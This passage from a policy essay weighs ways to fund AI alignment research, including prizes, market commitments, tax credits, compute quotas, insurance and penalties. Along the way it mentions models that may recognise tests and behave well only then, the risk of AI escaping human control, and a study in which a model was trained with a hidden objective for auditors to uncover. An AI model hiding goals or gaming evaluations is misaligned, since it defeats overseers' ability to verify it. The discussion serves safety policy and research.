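Other firms may compete for the money. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of success and the winners split the prize, three firms will enter. A fourth would stay out, because with four contestants the prize is worth only about $55 million to each. With three, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent. The sponsor's expected cost is $183 million in today's money, almost the same as giving each firm a $60 million grant. But with a prize, the sponsor does not have to pick the three firms, and it pays nothing if they all fail.

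In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments for AI safety alongside ordinary grants. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated specification. The best evidence on how firms respond to a promised market comes from vaccines.

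Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. Health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in 1993, and a 1986 law protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold relative to trials for other diseases. Each lasting extra dollar of yearly sales increased research spending by about 6 cents a year. At that rate, governments would have to create $1 billion a year of lasting demand for better-aligned AI to increase research spending by about $60 million a year.

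Finkelstein found no similar increase in earlier, more basic research. Firms seem to have tested vaccines scientists already had some idea how to make, much as energy inventors drew on existing devices when prices rose.

Unlike those policies, the pneumococcal commitment was designed to produce new vaccines. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, and it kills many children in poor countries. Donors promised $1.5 billion towards buying vaccines against it. A manufacturer received up to $3.50 a dose from the buyer, plus $3.50 from the donors on early doses, and agreed in return to keep supplying the vaccine at the lower price for ten years. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that firms developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Use of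 the vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

Two of the three vaccines were already in late development when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can persuade firms to build factories than that it can persuade them to invent something.

Alignment methods that have worked only on small models are at a similar stage. Government agencies could promise to pay 20 percent extra on their first $5 billion of spending on AI agents that pass an independent test for deception. Developers whose agents passed would share the extra $1 billion. The contract could require them to license their methods cheaply to competitors, as the vaccine makers had to supply doses at low prices.

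The specification would be harder to write than the one for a vaccine. A bacterium changes slowly, so the donors could describe in 2009 what they would still want ten years later, but a test for today's agents could be obsolete before any developer passed it. A sponsor also cannot specify a type of failure that nobody has thought of yet, so research to find such failures needs funding in advance.

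### Paying for the work

Some funders already pay for alignment research without waiting for an accident or a law. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now named Coefficient Giving, issued a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, on the grounds that AI might soon transform society and might pursue the wrong goals. It planned to spend about $40 million. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Although small for a company like Anthropic, these sums are large for a university laboratory.

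Factors other than money can also limit alignment research. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the programme. The foundation had also been surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" projects it could find.

A grant to a developer can also replace the company's own money. In the budget model, the firm that bears 10 percent of the harm would spend $92 million on alignment research without a grant. If a government gives it $50 million for that research, the firm can cut its own spending to $42 million and do the same amount. A grant to a university is less likely to replace company spending, and if the grant makes alignment research more productive, a developer that now spends nothing on it may start.

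A tax credit adds to a firm's research spending rather than simply replacing it, because it lowers the cost of each extra dollar of research. With a 25 percent credit, a dollar of alignment research costs the firm 75 cents. The same firm then spends $120 million, and the remaining probability of failure falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. The credit costs taxpayers $30 million and produces about $29 million of extra research. If it covered only spending above the original $92 million, the same increase would cost them $7 million, although a firm that expected such a credit would have a reason to spend less beforehand. Neither version would lead a firm that bears less than 3 percent of the harm to fund alignment research, since it would lose money on the research even at 75 cents on the dollar.

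Tax credits also give firms a reason to relabel what they already do. China once gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported was other spending they had relabeled. It would be even easier to relabel other work as alignment research. A developer that tests whether its coding agent finishes tasks correctly could describe the whole project as alignment research, and a tax inspector would struggle to prove otherwise.

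### Requiring a minimum share

Bengio and colleagues also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. That third would cover more than alignment research, since it includes defences against misuse and work on bias.

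The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, goes much further in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests that the US government require developers to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for capability research, so safety would receive five sixths of all research compute, compared with the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week in 2026. The main purpose is to slow capability research once AI can fully automate software engineering. For now, the group recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

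The proposal addresses relabelling by requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from everything they run on their safety compute. Regulators would then not have to decide whether each project was safety or capability research. A company would have little reason to use this compute to improve its models' abilities, because it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Outside auditors with access to the company's records would check that it had published what it should.

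The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a developer that must publish its experiments may keep its best algorithms out of them, and that research on an outdated system may not apply to the one the developer sells. The group would therefore let developers keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the rules worked.

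The publication rule keeps developers from benefiting by disguising capability research, but it doesn't reward them for doing alignment research well. A developer could meet its minimum by running and publishing thousands of easy, repetitive experiments. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate the compute to nonprofit safety groups, which seems better when a company has no interest in the results.

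A minimum could also take effect only when AI becomes more dangerous. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed one, it would have incentives to move resources into making such research safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading existing AI. Bengio and colleagues similarly favour rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set milestones. Because the requirement would take effect without another vote in the legislature, a developer that expected to reach the threshold next year would have a reason to hire alignment researchers this year.

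But somebody has to decide when a company has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic set for itself. Both sides would have had much more reason to argue if large costs had depended on whether the threshold had been crossed.

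### Customers or capability research

A company that has to give more compute to safety must take it from something else. Gan asks whether the company should take it from customers or from capability research, and when.

In Gan's model, a developer starts with 45 percent of its compute serving customers, 50 percent in capability research and 5 percent in safety research. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts, and assumes a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI at full speed. The 18-month period and the 75 percent chance come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The results depend on these assumptions and are not forecasts.

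The danger in each month equals

(danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. Half of the initial safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn by watching models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent makes knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

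Capability research has diminishing returns too, so halving its share of compute slows it only to 71 percent of its former pace at any given date and level of capability. Because the developer's total compute doubles every six months, the developer reaches the final milestone only 4.1 months late.

Gan then supposes that a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months. That value grows with the square root of the compute behind the services, so customers can give up nearly 10 of their 45 percentage points of compute.

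| How the developer uses the compute that customers give up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with safety at 5 percent | 75% |
| Safety at 14.8 percent throughout | 58% |
| Safety at 26 percent at first, then back to 5 percent | 52% |
| Safety share adjusted in twelve steps, highest at the start | 51% |

Early safety research does more good because it reduces all later danger. Customers also give up less, since models are weaker and compute is scarcer at the start. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the best schedule reduces it to 14 percent. Making the same sacrifice earlier lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points, which is a strong argument for early funding if Gan's model of how knowledge accumulates is roughly right.

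Taking the compute from capability research also slows the developer's progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each new level of capability. At the 14.8 percent allocation, moving a little more compute from capability research to safety reduces danger by 25 percent more than moving the same amount from customers. But customers have to wait longer for better models, and for the chips that the developer frees up when it finishes its research.

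Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. If all of them can, taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger per unit of service lost. If none of them can, taking it from capability research is better by about the same margin. The two options are equal when customers would receive 63.5 percent of all compute after the final milestone.

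Changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it is the better choice even when every chip can later serve customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests capability research is the better source, although the figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models. Capability research is also the better source if the regulator will accept a loss to customers of more than about 30 percent, because each further cut in their compute hurts them more than the last.

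Gan's model describes how a regulator should divide compute between safety and capability research, assuming that the developer obeys. It leaves out reacting rivals and the profit motive, and at first it assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability. When Gan drops this last assumption, a fixed division of compute can leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than one chosen by a regulator who knew how the two kinds of research interact. If safety research adds nothing to capability, not knowing how productive it will be raises that chance by less than 0.3 points. A regulator would therefore gain more from finding out which alignment projects also improve capability than from predicting which will succeed.

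Such a regulator would have few commitments or compute figures to rely on today. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and admit independent auditors but does not set an amount of compute for safety. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

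### Insurance pools and penalties set in advance

An insurance pool could fund research that no single developer would pay for. Suppose each of five developers has a 0.5 percent chance a year of owing $20 billion. A research programme costs $150 million and halves this risk at all five for one year, after which new models make its methods obsolete. The programme would save each developer $50 million in expected claims, so none would fund it alone, but a pool that insured all five would save $250 million and would fund it.

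*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a compulsory pool and proposes barring developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. The programme would save a captive only $50 million, so the captive would have no more reason to pay for it than its owner.

The pool, like a judgment-proof firm, saves nothing by preventing harm beyond the $20 billion it covers. It also needs an estimate of each member's risk, or careless developers will pay the same as careful ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* piloted an assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is the kind of information an insurer would want. But an insurer needs a numerical estimate of risk to set a premium, and the AI Futures Project observes that an existing METR assessment doesn't give one.

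A penalty tied to a test works more like a prize in reverse. Suppose a new law will require developers to take a test in two years and pay $10 million for each attack on an outsider per 1,000 simulated tasks. A developer that expects 20 attacks per 1,000 tasks would owe $200 million. Halving the rate would save it $100 million, worth about $83 million today, so it has a reason to start a $60 million research project now if the project would achieve that. But if it sees a 50% chance that the legislature will repeal the charge, the expected saving is worth only about $41 million today, which is less than the project's cost, so it waits.

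A charge that rises gradually may be more believable than a ban, because the government can collect it even if every developer does badly on the test. The government also does not have to fund a $500 million prize. But the charge does not reward a university or start-up that solves the problem unless a developer buys its method.

Prizes and penalties also encourage different kinds of dishonesty. A prize contestant wants to show the judges its method and may exaggerate how well it works, while a developer facing a penalty wants the test to find as little as possible. Bengio and colleagues propose making developers legally responsible if their safety claims later prove false, which would discourage both kinds of dishonesty as long as the false claims were eventually discovered.

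The AI Futures Project proposes a broader version, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could meet the limit in the cheapest way available, including by using a safer but less efficient design. But the group warns that this may not encourage long-term alignment research, because a developer could stay under the limit by monitoring its current models more closely. Any penalty based on next year's test may fail to encourage long-term research for the same reason.

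### Checking that alignment has improved

All these instruments work better if someone can tell whether a model has become better aligned, but some popular tests measured this poorly. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) examined whether safety scores measured anything other than general capability. They combined each chat model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on safety tests.

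Models that scored higher on capability tests also tended to score higher on two common measures of alignment with human preferences. The correlation with capability was 79 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the answer they prefer. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A prize for a higher MT-Bench score would therefore have gone largely to whoever trained the biggest model. Ren and colleagues named this danger safetywashing, which means presenting capability progress as safety progress.

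The models in that study are now old, and people's preference between two answers was never a good measure of hidden misalignment, but the method is still useful. A sponsor could predict a model's score from its capability and pay only for improvement beyond that. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which safety tests would correlate with capability, so the sponsor would have to measure the correlation before offering money. They also caution that a low correlation does not make a test good.

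Newer tests count harmful actions, and a more capable model does not automatically do better on them, as GPT-6 Astra's results in AISI's simulations showed. But models may recognise these tests, so paying developers based on the results would give them another reason to train models that behave well mainly when they detect a test.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much for outsiders to verify yet. She has investigated AI incidents with METR, and argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. She also argues that it is hard to tell whether a company has improved its model or only taught it to do well on the company's own alignment tests, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much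 more evidence, in enough detail for competitors to try each other's methods and for scientists to judge the investigators.

METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate the difficulty. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR did not think the company's report adequately supported this conclusion.

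In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A bonus for low risk would therefore have rewarded Anthropic largely for the limits of its models. An insurer that cut Anthropic's premium on the same grounds would have had to raise it again once Anthropic had a stronger model.

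Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto what they publish about risk. The company can still remove confidential details, as it did from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An insurer or prize judge with this kind of access could make a better-informed decision, but a competitor who lost the prize could not check that decision.

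Results are easier to check when the failure has been planted deliberately. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Because the organisers knew the answer, they could judge the teams without a theory of alignment. A sponsor could hold such a contest every few months with new models and new hidden objectives, and pay for each objective that a team found. The prize would fund better detection tools, but a planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, so success in the contest would not prove that the tools could catch a model that became deceptive unintentionally.
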